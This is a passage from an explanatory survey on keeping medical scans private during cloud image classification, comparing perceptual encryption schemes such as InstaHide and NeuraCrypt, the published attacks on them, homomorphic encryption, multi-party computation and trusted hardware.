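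The distinguishing attack is the usual game of guessing which of two images was encoded, except that both images have the same label, so a scheme that reveals only the label passes. In the recovery attack, the attacker must produce an image that is close to the original by some agreed measure.

Useful encodings tend to fail the distinguishing test. Suppose, for example, that classifiers trained on the clinic's encoded scans can answer 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart is enlarged or whether the patient is a man, each with 90 per cent accuracy. The attacker knows both candidate scans and therefore the true answers for each. The classifiers' answers for the encoded scan will match the right candidate on about 18 questions and the wrong one on about 10, so the attacker almost always guesses correctly.

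Carlini and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the classifiers' error rate on encoded images, and let $\gamma$ be the share of questions on which almost any image differs from a given list of answers. The gap between the attacker's rates of right and wrong identification is then at least

$$0.99 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

With roughly 140 independent questions, $\gamma$ can be 0.4. An error rate of 10 per cent then gives a gap of 0.74, so the attacker wins the game 87 per cent of the time. The example with 20 questions suggests that the bound is conservative.

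This argument does not apply to an encoding made for a single question. In the extreme, the clinic could replace each scan with its diagnosis, which hides everything else perfectly, but then it would not need the provider. For less extreme cases, Carlini and colleagues proved that if a model can classify the encodings reasonably well, then either an attacker can distinguish encodings of images with the same label, or the same method yields a classifier that is almost never wrong. So if nobody can build a near-perfect classifier for the task, an attacker can distinguish encodings of images with the same label.

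Another of their theorems shows that any useful encoding lets some attacker distinguish two datasets that differ in one image, with an advantage of the order of $1/n$ for $n$ images. For 1,000 scans, the guaranteed advantage is a few hundredths of a percentage point. Cryptographers want the advantage to be negligible, so this result matters much more to them than it would to a clinic.

The provider also keeps the encoded scans after training and can combine them with other data to train any number of further models. Cryptographic protocols for joint computation prevent this, but they need several rounds of messages, whereas an encoding is sent in one.

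The theorems do not rule out weaker guarantees. Carlini and colleagues state that an encoding might still resist recovery attacks, but that nobody can settle this in general without first choosing a measure of closeness. An encoding can also add enough noise to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on any one image, but the noise reduces accuracy.

The 2020 theory assumes an encoding without a secret key, which limits how far it applies to perceptual encryption. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) observed in *NeuraCrypt is not private* that the distinguishing attacks also work on encodings with a key if the attacker can have images of their choice encoded. The theorems do not cover a common-key scheme whose owner never encodes anything for an attacker.

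### InstaHide

InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, two well-known proposals from the same family, show how such schemes have fared in practice. Neither is strictly perceptual encryption, since InstaHide blends images irreversibly and NeuraCrypt's output is not an image, so an attack on them may not work on scrambled blocks. But both let an ordinary network train on disguised images, and both came with stronger promises than the scrambling schemes do.

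Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) designed *InstaHide* to let several hospitals train a network together without exposing their images. It blends each private image with several others, mostly from a large public collection, at random strengths. It then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which are centred on zero at this stage. Each encryption uses a new blend and new signs, so there is no fixed key to steal. According to Huang and colleagues, the result hides everything in the image "except for its label".

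Slides from Princeton University (2020), where the method originated, give the designers' conjecture that extracting significant information would take about $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of public images and $k$ the number of images in each blend. With a million public images and $k = 6$, that is $10^{24}$ steps. The designers also released a challenge consisting of 5,000 encryptions, 50 for each of 100 private images.

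Carlini and colleagues recovered close copies of all 100 private images. The sign flips hide far less than a one-time pad does. A pixel of −0.6 becomes −0.6 or 0.6 with equal probability, so its magnitude is still visible. The conjecture did not help either, because the attack did not need to find the public images. The attackers trained a network to recognise when two encryptions contained the same private image, and once they had grouped the encryptions, the public images averaged out like noise. Blending in more images made the attack work better, although it was supposed to make the scheme safer.

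The general attack scores 0.90 on structural similarity on the designers' own leaderboard, published with *InstaHide Challenge* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020). It took about two hours each on a GPU and a CPU, after ten hours of preparation. A separate attack, on a weak random-number generator, scores 0.98, but the designers rightly describe that weakness as a flaw in the implementation rather than the method.

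InstaHide's designers responded to the attack by changing the scheme's stated purpose. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, quotes the senior author, Sanjeev Arora, as saying that it "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". Carlini objects that the paper contained no such warning before the attack. The revised paper includes one, and the designers admit in a footnote that their security analysis may need revision. Arora's team had also said that the attack was not yet cost-effective, but Carlini put its cost at under 20 dollars of rented computing time.

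A better reply, though only partly true, was that the attack needs many encryptions of the same image, whereas a client who only wants a classification sends one. By default, InstaHide encrypts each test image several times, for example ten, and averages the model's predictions. Carlini and colleagues also attacked single encryptions, assuming that the attacker has the complete public collection. In a test with four images in each blend, they identified all three public images in 69 per cent of cases, and subtracting these left a nearly perfect copy of the private one. An attacker who does not know the public collection learns much less from a single encryption.

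*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2022) showed that altering the images before blending, for instance by shifting them, easily defeats the first attack on InstaHide. It then presented a new attack that recovers the private images despite these alterations.

### NeuraCrypt and Syfer

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) rejected the scrambling schemes of Tanaka and of Sirichotedumrong and colleagues in *NeuraCrypt* because the schemes "do not offer privacy against realistic attacks". Their own method is meant for a hospital that wants to publish X-rays and diagnoses so that anyone can train a model on them. The hospital's key is a neural network with random weights that turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into 2,048 numbers. The hospital then shuffles the patches separately for each X-ray.

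The encoding hardly reduced accuracy, which the researchers measured as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. Models trained on one collection of chest X-rays averaged 0.80 with and without the encoding. On a second collection, they scored 0.79 with the encoding and 0.77 without it.

The paper also contains a proof of perfect privacy, but for an ideal encoder, not NeuraCrypt. The ideal encoder swaps every possible X-ray for a random one with the same diagnosis, so the output reveals only the diagnosis. Building it would require a list of all possible X-rays with their diagnoses. Yala and colleagues stated that the proof does not extend to NeuraCrypt. They tested NeuraCrypt with their own attacks, which failed, and invited others to try.

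In one of the two challenges, the attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in a different order and has to match them. Carlini and colleagues matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine. They started by comparing small patches, which was right only about 70 per cent of the time. This was enough to match 2 per cent of the images, and those matches helped them find half, then all of them. The attack also reconstructed the hospital's secret network. Cryptographers tend to abandon a cipher at the first small weakness because attackers can build on it in this way.

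In a statement printed in the same paper, Yala and colleagues replied that the second challenge remained unsolved. In that challenge, as in their planned use, the attacker has only the encodings and unrelated public X-rays. They argued that an attacker who already holds every original has no reason to attack. They conceded that the current version was insecure in the matching test and blamed the non-linear step between its layers.

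Carlini and colleagues answered that known originals are easy to get, since anyone can have a scan taken at the hospital and ask for a copy. They also built an obviously insecure scheme that passes the second challenge. They proved that any encoder with the main properties of the ideal one would let whoever runs it build a near-perfect classifier from two labelled examples, so the hospital would need to have solved the diagnostic problem before it could encode its data.

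The theorem rules out an ideal encoder, but not an imperfect one that is good enough. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ciphertext-only attack, so for now NeuraCrypt is safe where only encoded images are released. They add that a hospital cannot withdraw a published dataset, so an attack found ten years later would still expose it.

The NeuraCrypt group then tried to measure privacy directly in *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022), which combines random layers with layers trained to confuse an attacker. Their measure, guesswork, is the number of guesses an attacker needs to find one correct pair among 10,000 originals and their 10,000 encodings. Random guessing takes about 9,999 guesses.

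| Encoding | Guesswork | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (best model on plain X-rays) | – | 0.86 |
| InstaHide | 1 | – |
| DP-Image (noise for differential privacy) | 1,379 | 0.53 |
| Syfer | 8,411 | 0.78 |

Syfer's result is much better than InstaHide's, and it comes with a stated definition that others can try to refute. But the figure of 8,411 depends on the attacking networks that Yala and colleagues trained, and a better attacker could lower it. They also assume that the attacker cannot get images encoded with the hospital's key. Adding noise gives a proven guarantee, but at this strength the resulting model was barely better than guessing.

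### Scores that measure appearance

Papers on image ciphers usually support their security claims with statistical scores. Alghamdi and Munir (2024), in *Image Encryption Algorithms*, review a whole set of them for newcomers to the field. Ranke and colleagues list the target values for the most common ones:

| Score | What it measures | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | how evenly the 256 pixel values occur | 8 bits |
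| Neighbour correlation | how similar adjacent pixels are | 0 |
| Pixel change rate (NPCR) | share of encrypted pixels that change after a small change to the image or key | 99.6% |
| Average change (UACI) | average size of those changes, relative to 255 | 33.5% |
| Key space | number of possible keys | at least $2^{128}$ |

The one-time pad shows why these scores are not evidence of security. If the clinic combines one scan with a random pad and never uses the pad again, it has perfect secrecy. If it uses the same pad for every scan, combining two encrypted scans cancels the pad and leaves the two chests laid over each other. Each encrypted scan, taken by itself, looks equally random in both cases. Entropy is close to 8 bits, correlation is close to 0, and there are $2^{2{,}097{,}152}$ possible keys. The scores are therefore the same for a perfectly secret cipher as for the kind of mistake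 that let Hauptmann and Adler's network produce recognisable photographs.

The change rate can also give a good cipher a low score. If somebody alters one pixel of the scan and encrypts the scan again with the same one-time pad, only one of the 262,144 encrypted pixels changes, so the pad scores 0.0004 per cent instead of 99.6.

Preishuber and colleagues made the same point experimentally in 2018 for ciphers based on chaotic maps. They built obviously insecure ciphers that did well in the usual statistical tests. In 2026, Ranke and colleagues still used the scores to describe how strongly a method alters an image, but warned that they do not prove that the method resists reconstruction of the image or recognition of what it shows.

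InstaHide's designers made a similar mistake when they called the encryptions of different images "indistinguishable". Carlini objects that they based this claim on similar-looking histograms and one statistical test. This is like calling a cipher secure because its output contains about as many ones as zeros.

Perceptual encryption does badly on several of these measures anyway, because it is designed to keep neighbouring pixels alike or leave the histogram unchanged. Its designers therefore rely more on the number of possible keys, but the main attacks on InstaHide and NeuraCrypt did not work by trying keys.

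### How well the replies hold up

Kiya and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot mount a chosen-plaintext attack, which does put common-key schemes outside the theorems on instance encoding. This is weak protection in practice, though, because the attack on NeuraCrypt used only known images, not chosen ones. Yala and colleagues themselves accept that an attacker could realistically obtain a few originals. Kiya and colleagues' argument is strongest for a clinic that writes its own encryption software, encrypts only its own scans and never releases the original of an encrypted scan. A clinic cannot promise the last of these if its patients may ask for their scans.

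Cryptographers would also question limiting the attacker in this way. They assume a strong attacker partly as a safety margin, because attacks that at first need chosen images are often improved until they need only known images or none.

Using a new key for each image removes the determinism that Chang and Case object to, but the scheme still fails the indistinguishability test if a model can classify the encrypted images. Hirose and colleagues' model correctly classified more than 90 per cent of photographs, each encrypted with a new key, so the model itself can distinguish an encrypted frog from an encrypted cat.

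Per-image keys also make the theory apply to the scheme again. If no secret lasts longer than one image, anyone can draw random keys and produce encodings just like the client's, without access to the client's software. This applies to Hirose and colleagues' street-scene scheme, which has no shared key, but only in part to their earlier one, which keeps the order of the blocks secret. InstaHide also used fresh randomness for every image.

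The most convincing reply is that leaking the label is acceptable when the provider's job is to produce it. Carlini and colleagues concede this by comparing only images with the same label. The reply does not help the clinic, whose label is the diagnosis. To reduce this problem, Syfer renames the diagnoses at random, so the model's builder sees class 1 and class 2 without being told which is which.

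Even where revealing the label is harmless, supporters would have to show that the encrypted images leak little else, and accuracy figures do not measure that. Using a vision transformer on scrambled images is attractive because one encoding can serve many tasks, but the theorems' privacy results are worst for encodings of this kind.

The theory does not rule out Kiya and colleagues' claim that nobody can recover visual information that identifies a person, place or time. Carlini complained that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so no experiment could disprove its privacy claim. Kiya and colleagues' claim is easier to test, because reconstructing a recognisable face from a scrambled photograph would refute it for that scheme.

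## The case for standard ciphers plus secure computation

Critics of perceptual encryption propose that the clinic keep using encryption that passes the indistinguishability test and that the provider change how it computes. The provider can use homomorphic encryption or a trusted execution environment, or share the work with another party so that neither holds the scan.

### A calculation on encrypted numbers

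To let the provider add and multiply numbers that it cannot read, the clinic needs a different kind of cipher from AES.

Suppose a model has to calculate 3 times one pixel plus 2 times another, and the pixels are 12 and 20. The answer is 76. The clinic picks a secret number, 4,321, and does all its arithmetic modulo 10,000, which means keeping only the last four digits. To encrypt a pixel $m$, it picks a fresh random number $a$ and a small error $e$, and sends the pair $(a, b)$, where

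$$b = 4321\,a + 10\,m + e \pmod{10{,}000}.$$

For the pixel 12, $a = 2718$ and $e = 1$ give $b = 4599$. For the pixel 20, $a = 5604$ and $e = -1$ give $b = 5083$. The provider sees only the two pairs. It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2 and adds them:

$$3\,(2718,\ 4599) + 2\,(5604,\ 5083) = (9362,\ 3963) \pmod{10{,}000}$$

The clinic subtracts $4321 \times 9362$ from 3963, keeps the last four digits and gets 761. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 76.

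The factor of 10 leaves room for the errors. Here the total error is only 1, but if both errors had been 1, it would have been 5, and the clinic could not have been sure which way to round. Real schemes leave far more room. Without the errors, anyone who knew a few pixels could solve for the secret with school algebra.

Anyone could break this toy version by trying all 10,000 secrets. In CKKS, the scheme behind most work on encrypted images, the secret has tens of thousands of coefficients and the modulus can be more than 1,700 bits long. Its security depends on the difficulty of a lattice problem rather than factoring, and the post-quantum key-exchange standard relies on a problem from the same family. Because each encryption uses a new $a$, two encryptions of the same scan look unrelated, as they do with AES in a secure mode.

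### Why multiplications and activation functions are expensive

Additions are cheap because the provider simply adds the pairs. Multiplying two encrypted numbers causes two problems.

The first is the size of the numbers. The two ciphertexts above hold 121 and 199, which stand for 12 and 20 at a scale of 10. Their product is 24,079, which stands for about 240 at a scale of 100. But the arithmetic keeps only the last four digits, so the clinic would get 4,079 and read it as 41. To avoid this, the clinic has to start with a much larger modulus. After each multiplication, the provider divides the numbers by 10 to return to the old scale, and the modulus shrinks by the same factor, so a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of these steps, called levels. Multiplying by an unencrypted weight also uses up a level, because the weights of a real network are fractions such as 0.37, which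 the provider has to scale up to whole numbers.

The second problem is that the product depends on the square of the secret. To return it to the usual form, the provider needs extra key material from the clinic and must run a long calculation called key-switching. *FEnc²* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the graphics processor (GPU) it tested, adding two ciphertexts or multiplying one by plain weights takes about 0.15 milliseconds, while multiplying two ciphertexts takes about 4.8 milliseconds.

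A provider that knows its own weights rarely needs to multiply two ciphertexts in a convolution, but it does need to shift the numbers within a ciphertext, which takes as much computation. CKKS packs up to 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext, so the clinic's scan would fill eight, and every operation acts on all the numbers in a ciphertext at once. A filter has to combine each pixel with its neighbours, which sit elsewhere in the same ciphertext. Because the provider cannot pick out single positions, it has to shift the whole list, and every shift requires key-switching. A 3 by 3 filter needs eight shifted copies. These shifts account for about 70 per cent of the running time when existing systems classify a single large photograph.

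When the levels run out, the provider has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. The provider runs the decryption procedure with an encrypted copy of the secret key, which produces a new ciphertext of the same number with some of the levels restored. This is very slow and itself uses 13 to 15 levels. In *Cheddar* (2024), a fast GPU library for homomorphic encryption, bootstrapping took 76 per cent of the time needed to classify one small image.

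Activation functions cause most of the refreshing. A network usually applies ReLU between its layers, replacing negative numbers with zero and keeping positive ones. This requires a comparison, but the provider can only add and multiply. CryptoNets, the 2016 system that began this line of work, replaced ReLU with squaring, which takes one multiplication. Squaring was good enough for recognizing handwritten digits, but deep networks train badly with it.

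Later systems approximate the usual activation functions with higher-degree polynomials. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023) approximates ReLU by chaining three polynomials of degree 15, 15 and 27. This takes 14 levels, but a refresh in its set-up leaves only 10. SiLU, a smoother function of similar shape, needs 7. Switching from ReLU to SiLU in ResNet-20, a 20-layer ResNet, cut the number of refreshes from 37 to 19 and the time per CIFAR-10 photograph from 618 to 301 seconds on one processor thread. On unencrypted images, the network with SiLU was 0.6 points less accurate.

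Ebel and colleagues also used averaging instead of max pooling, which needs comparisons to pick the largest value in a small area. Apart from these changes, they could load standard pretrained networks and only had to fine-tune them.

### What encrypted inference costs now

According to *Pacifo* (2026), an early encrypted version of ResNet-20 needed half an hour per image, and better packing later cut this to about six minutes. The table shows more recent results from *FHEON* (2025), *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), *NPUFHE* (2026) and Ran and colleagues. ImageNet photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels, have about 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images and fall into 1,000 classes.

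| Network and images | Time per image | Accuracy (plain images) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 403 s | 92.2% (92.8%) | *FHEON* |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.35 s in a batch of 256 | 92.2% (92.8%) | *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 9.87 s on Huawei's Ascend AI chip | 92.2% (92.4%) | *NPUFHE* |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 240 s in a batch of 16, one GPU | 66.8% | Ran and colleagues |
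| MobileNet, ImageNet | 328 s in a batch of 16, one CPU | 72.0% | Ran and colleagues |

The batch figures are averages, so eight seconds per image in a batch of 256 means that all the answers arrive together after about 36 minutes. This suits a clinic that sends its scans overnight, but not a doctor waiting for one result.

Faster times have been published. *Cheddar* classified a single CIFAR-10 photograph in 1.5 seconds in 2024 on an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory, though GPUs with 16 or 24 GB ran out of memory. For ImageNet, *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that a system called HyPHEN takes tens of seconds to run ResNet-18 on one GPU. Differences in hardware, batch size and activation function make the published times hard to compare, but minutes per ImageNet photograph is typical and tens of seconds is good.

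Encrypted inference is still far slower than ordinary inference. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WHET*, describe a network that classifies an image in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor but takes 1,447 seconds under encryption, more than 30,000 times as long. They estimate that a specialised chip of their design would cut encrypted inference to between 33 and 239 milliseconds. Such chips would greatly weaken the objection about speed if they reached the market, but for now the chip is only a design, and providers cannot rent it.

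The best-known commercial use of homomorphic encryption for images is Apple's private visual search, cited by Kim and colleagues, which identifies landmarks in a user's photos. As Apple described it in 2024, a neural network on the phone turns the part of the photo that may show a landmark into a short list of numbers, which the phone encrypts. Apple's servers compare the encrypted list with the lists for known landmarks and return an encrypted result. This comparison consists almost entirely of multiplying by known numbers and adding, so it needs no activation functions. The system shows that homomorphic encryption works at the scale of a phone maker's customers, but Apple's servers don't run a deep network on encrypted data.

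### Dividing the work

Secure multi-party computation hides the scan by splitting it. To share the pixel 120 between two companies, the clinic picks a random number below 1,000, say 733, and sends it to one of them. It sends 387 to the other, because 733 + 387 = 1,120, which is 120 modulo 1,000. Either number alone reveals nothing about the pixel, as with a one-time pad. To multiply the pixel by 3, each company triples its own share, giving 199 and 161 modulo 1,000, and these add up to 360. The companies can therefore add shared values and multiply them by known weights without communicating. Comparisons, which ReLU requires, need many messages back and forth. *SecONNds* (2025) reports that comparisons took about 60 to 140 seconds in earlier two-party systems on ImageNet, and that convolutions alone required between 124 and 217 MiB of traffic in those systems. If the two companies pool their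 shares, they can read the scan. The clinic can avoid this risk by acting as one of the two parties, but it then has to stay online and do part of the computation.

A related design combines homomorphic encryption with computation by the client. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, the server computes a convolution on encrypted numbers and returns the result. The client decrypts it, applies the exact ReLU, encrypts it again and sends it back for the next layer. This avoids both polynomial approximations and bootstrapping. The system, called Safhire, took 379 seconds on 32 threads to classify an ImageNet photograph with ResNet-34, and its accuracy was 70.2 per cent. Ebel and colleagues' fully encrypted system took about three hours on one thread.

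But client and server exchanged 1.9 GB for that one photograph, which is 150 kilobytes uncompressed. The 379 seconds don't include this transfer, which would add two and a half minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Safhire has a setting that needs only 0.4 GB, but its calculation takes 47 minutes. Rounding the numbers to 12 bits instead of 16 saved about a minute and cut accuracy to 49.5 per cent. The client also sees intermediate results, which the server shuffles before sending because the client could use them to work out the provider's weights.

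Other proposals encrypt only part of the image. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) encrypts a region of 32 by 32 pixels and leaves the rest readable, which cut the time for the VGG-11 network from 4,518 to 251 seconds. This might suit a photograph with one face in it, but almost everything in a chest scan is sensitive.

*PRICE* (2026) keeps the first part of the network on the user's side and encrypts only its output, which the cloud then classifies. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) does much the same with microscope images of tissue. The hospital runs a vision transformer and encrypts only the 768 numbers that summarise the image. The server needs just 66 milliseconds per image for the last step, without a GPU, because the hospital has already done nearly all the calculation. Accuracy is 90.0 per cent.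 This division of work is useful when a provider wants to keep its final classifier secret or when several hospitals train one together, but it does little for a clinic that uses a provider because the clinic cannot run a large network.

### Sending the image under AES

Homomorphic ciphertexts are large, up to 24 MiB each in Kim and colleagues' set-up, so a client with a slow connection can instead send images encrypted with AES and have the server convert them to homomorphic ciphertexts. With AES in counter mode, the client encrypts its AES key homomorphically, sends it once, and then encrypts each image with AES as usual. The server uses the encrypted key to run AES on the public counter values under homomorphic encryption, which produces an encrypted keystream. Combining this with the AES ciphertext cancels the keystream and leaves the image under homomorphic encryption. The server never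 handles the key or the image unencrypted.

*ArctyrEX* (2023) calls this method transciphering and estimates that it shrinks the upload by a factor of more than 16,000 for one homomorphic scheme. It also counts AES among the less suitable ciphers for this, because its byte substitutions, 160 per run of AES-128, take a lot of computation under encryption. Newer software is much faster. *A Haskell to FHE Transpiler* (2025) reports 8.4 seconds for AES-128 on up to 100 threads, compared with 22 minutes in an early implementation.

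But the clinic's scan consists of 16,384 AES blocks, so at 8.4 seconds each the conversion would take about 38 hours before the network could start. Even a CIFAR-10 photograph would take 27 minutes. If the clinic sent the scan as eight homomorphic ciphertexts of the largest size, the upload would take about 16 seconds at 100 megabits per second. An AES upload can be used for private inference, but for images the conversion usually takes far more time than the smaller upload saves. Ciphers designed for efficient evaluation under homomorphic encryption do better.

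### Decrypting inside protected hardware

With a trusted execution environment, the provider's computer does decrypt the scan. The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never receives, so an administrator who reads the memory sees only ciphertext. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to computation on the GPU and encrypt traffic between the GPU and the processor with AES.

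The clinic needs to verify that it is connected to such a machine and not to an ordinary server posing as one. In a procedure called attestation, the hardware signs a measurement, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it loaded at launch, and the clinic can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. After checking the signature and measurement, the clinic sets up an AES-encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine, where the software decrypts the scan and an ordinary neural network classifies it. Attestation also gives the clinic evidence of which program produced the answer, which homomorphic encryption alone does not.

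Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows models by running the same models on the same machine with it on and off. Well-configured language models lost 1 to 3 per cent of their speed on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, and under 1 per cent on a single GPU. Poorly configured ones lost 30 to 40 per cent. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low number, but they report that Nvidia found much the same. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took 21 to 30 per cent longer.

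None of these tests used image classifiers, but Asad and Grunseid's breakdown gives an idea of what to expect. The protection hardly slows the calculation itself, but it adds about 12 microseconds of communication each time the processor starts a task on the GPU. In a test program that started 181 small tasks in each step, a step took 6.4 milliseconds with the protection and 2.6 without it. Bundling the tasks into one almost eliminated the difference. An image classifier is also a series of small tasks and may finish in a few milliseconds, so starting each task separately could double its running time. Even then, it would be thousands of times faster than homomorphic encryption. Copying the clinic's scan to the GPU under encryption would take about a twentieth of a millisecond.

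In return, the clinic has to rely on the chip makers as well as on mathematics, trusting them to have designed the protection correctly and to keep their signing keys safe. It also has to trust the software inside, because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. A classifier that writes every scan to an unprotected disk would pass the check if nobody had inspected its code.

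Researchers have also broken the protected environments built into Intel and AMD processors. In October 2025, separate teams published attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker needed physical access to the server. TEE.fail worked on current memory modules and extracted keys used for attestation. Those keys would let an operator pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and their extraction also undermined the guarantee for attached Nvidia GPUs. WireTap and TEE.fail worked because the processors, to save time, encrypt memory deterministically, much as electronic codebook mode does.

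Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim their products stop such physical attacks. In the clinic's case, however, the provider or its data centre has physical access. Asad and Grunseid say the protection shuts out people with physical access, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Their study did not test security.

Some attacks work without a device. In January 2026, researchers at the German centre CISPA described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of the host's software interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD issued updates, but a flaw like this remains dangerous until the provider installs them. The memory attacks are harder to fix because they exploit a design choice in the hardware.

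Companies already use this approach with very large numbers of customers. When a request is too demanding for a phone, Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles it on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it, and the phone sends data only to servers that prove they are running a published version. Meta uses protected virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs to summarise WhatsApp messages, and Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. These accounts come from the companies themselves and are mostly about text. Cloud companies such as Google also rent out protected virtual machines with GPUs, which can give an image model the same protection.

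### Is secure computation still too slow?

One objection from supporters of perceptual encryption, raised by Sirichotedumrong and colleagues in 2019, is that CryptoNets ruled out the best networks. This limit no longer holds for convolutional networks. Ebel and colleagues ran an encrypted ResNet-50 on an ImageNet photograph and located objects in a 448-by-448-pixel image. On CIFAR-10, the encrypted networks in the table lose less than a point of accuracy, while most of the early scrambling schemes lost more.

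The objection about speed is stronger. Ranke and colleagues consider secure computation feasible for classifying images in small benchmarks but warn that its overhead can hinder scaling. That warning was fair, but how far it still applies depends on the size of the task. Homomorphic encryption is no longer slow for handwritten digits, as *NPUFHE* took 0.02 seconds per image with no loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, one to ten seconds on a good accelerator is acceptable for many uses.

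Whether secure computation is practical for images the size of the clinic's depends on how many there are and how soon the clinic needs the results. The scan has about five times as many pixels as an ImageNet photograph, so scaling up Ran and colleagues' figure gives a rough estimate of 20 minutes of GPU time per scan for an encrypted ResNet-18. At 100 scans a day, that would keep one or two GPUs busy around the clock, which is expensive for a small network but possible. An emergency department could not wait that long, and the method is far too slow for a surveillance camera that produces 30 frames a second.

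Vision transformers, on which the scrambling schemes do best, are even harder to run under encryption. The usual mid-sized one needs nearly ten times as much arithmetic per photograph as ResNet-18, and it compares patches using exponentials and division, which also need long polynomials under encryption. *SecMoE* (2026) notes that existing multi-party computation systems for transformers use basic language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than the ones people use in practice. In late 2026, the objection to purely cryptographic methods therefore still holds for vision transformers, large images in large numbers and anything in real time.

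It does not apply to protected hardware, which runs any of these networks, including the vision transformers, at close to normal speed and without retraining. Supporters of scrambling could reply that scrambled images work with any provider, while protected hardware requires particular chips and a provider willing to set them up. This is true of photo-sharing services, where users cannot ask the provider for anything. But the scrambling schemes that lose the least accuracy also need the provider's cooperation, because someone has to adapt the model to the client's key and install it at the provider.

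A better reply is that protected hardware replaces one unproven assumption with another. An operator who can open the server may be able to defeat the protection, and the attacks of 2025 cost little to build. However, an attacker generally has to tamper with a protected machine before or while it handles the scan, while a provider that has stored a year of scrambled scans can wait for someone to publish a better attack.

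## Can the original image be recovered?

The first disagreement among the three views is whether an attacker can already turn stored scrambled scans back into pictures. Supporters of perceptual encryption think a well-designed scheme prevents this, but critics doubt it.

Each published attack targets one kind of scrambling and assumes one kind of attacker. A scheme that resists an attacker who has only encrypted images may fail completely against one who also has a few originals. Most of the attacks come from the schemes' designers, especially Hitoshi Kiya's group at Tokyo Metropolitan University, which has repeatedly broken its own schemes.

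### What the number of keys means

Until 2019, researchers judged the learnable schemes only by counting keys, as Sirichotedumrong, Kinoshita and Kiya (2019) noted in *On the Security of Pixel-Based Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*. The count for block scrambling follows from its four steps. A colour photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels has $n = 3{,}072$ blocks of 16 by 16. The key puts them in one of $n!$ orders, gives each block one of eight orientations, inverts it or leaves it alone, and puts its colour channels in one of six orders:

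$$n! \cdot 8^n \cdot 2^n \cdot 6^n \approx 2^{51{,}393}$$

Block scrambling allows more possible scramblings than the $2^{256}$ keys of AES-256, but this comparison overstates its security. Software normally derives all the scrambling choices from a short key, and a 256-bit key can produce at most $2^{256}$ different scramblings. In a greyscale scan stored as a colour image, the three channels are equal, so reordering them does nothing and the factor $6^n$ disappears from the count. Even with these reductions, nobody could try all the keys.

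An attacker doesn't have to try every key, because a partly correct solution is recognisable. Someone who guesses 255 of the 256 bits of an AES key correctly still gets noise and cannot tell how close the guess was. But when two neighbouring blocks of a photograph are put back together, the picture continues smoothly from one to the other, even if the other 3,070 blocks are still scrambled. For the same reason, people can finish a 1,000-piece jigsaw in a few evenings even though it has about $2^{10{,}500}$ arrangements.

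The photograph has about 4.7 million pairs of blocks. Two blocks can be joined in at most 384 ways, because the second can sit on any of the first's four sides and be in any of 96 versions. Checking every possible join therefore takes fewer than two billion comparisons, or about $2^{31}$. The main difficulty for the attacker is that several blocks may fit equally well, for example when they all show clear sky.

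### Putting the blocks back together

A puzzle solver is a program that treats scrambled blocks as jigsaw pieces. It needs only the encrypted image and knowledge of the encryption method, so any provider could run one. Extended versions also handle blocks that were rotated, inverted or recoloured during encryption.

According to Kiya and colleagues, these programs do worse when an image has many blocks, when the blocks are small and when there is little colour. Each side of a 16 by 16 colour block has 48 numbers to compare with a neighbour, while a side of an 8 by 8 grey block has eight. With more blocks, there are also more wrong neighbours that happen to match. The greyscale version of encryption-then-compression (EtC) meets all three conditions.

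Vision transformers limit how finely an image can be divided for scrambling, because the scrambled blocks have to line up with the model's patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 has only 196 blocks to rearrange.

The first test of such images, by Chuman and Kiya (2022) in *Security Evaluation of Block-based Image Encryption for Vision Transformer*, used only five photographs from CIFAR-10 and five from ImageNet. They encrypted each photograph five times by rearranging, rotating and inverting its blocks, then ran a puzzle solver on each version and kept the best result, measured as the largest group of correctly joined blocks. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into 784 blocks of 8 by 8, the solver still assembled most of a CIFAR-10 photograph. It did much worse with an image of 384 by 384 pixels, which has 2,304 blocks of the same size.

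It also did worse on ImageNet, probably because enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs are so smooth that adjoining edges match almost exactly. Ten photographs are too few to say how many blocks would be safe.

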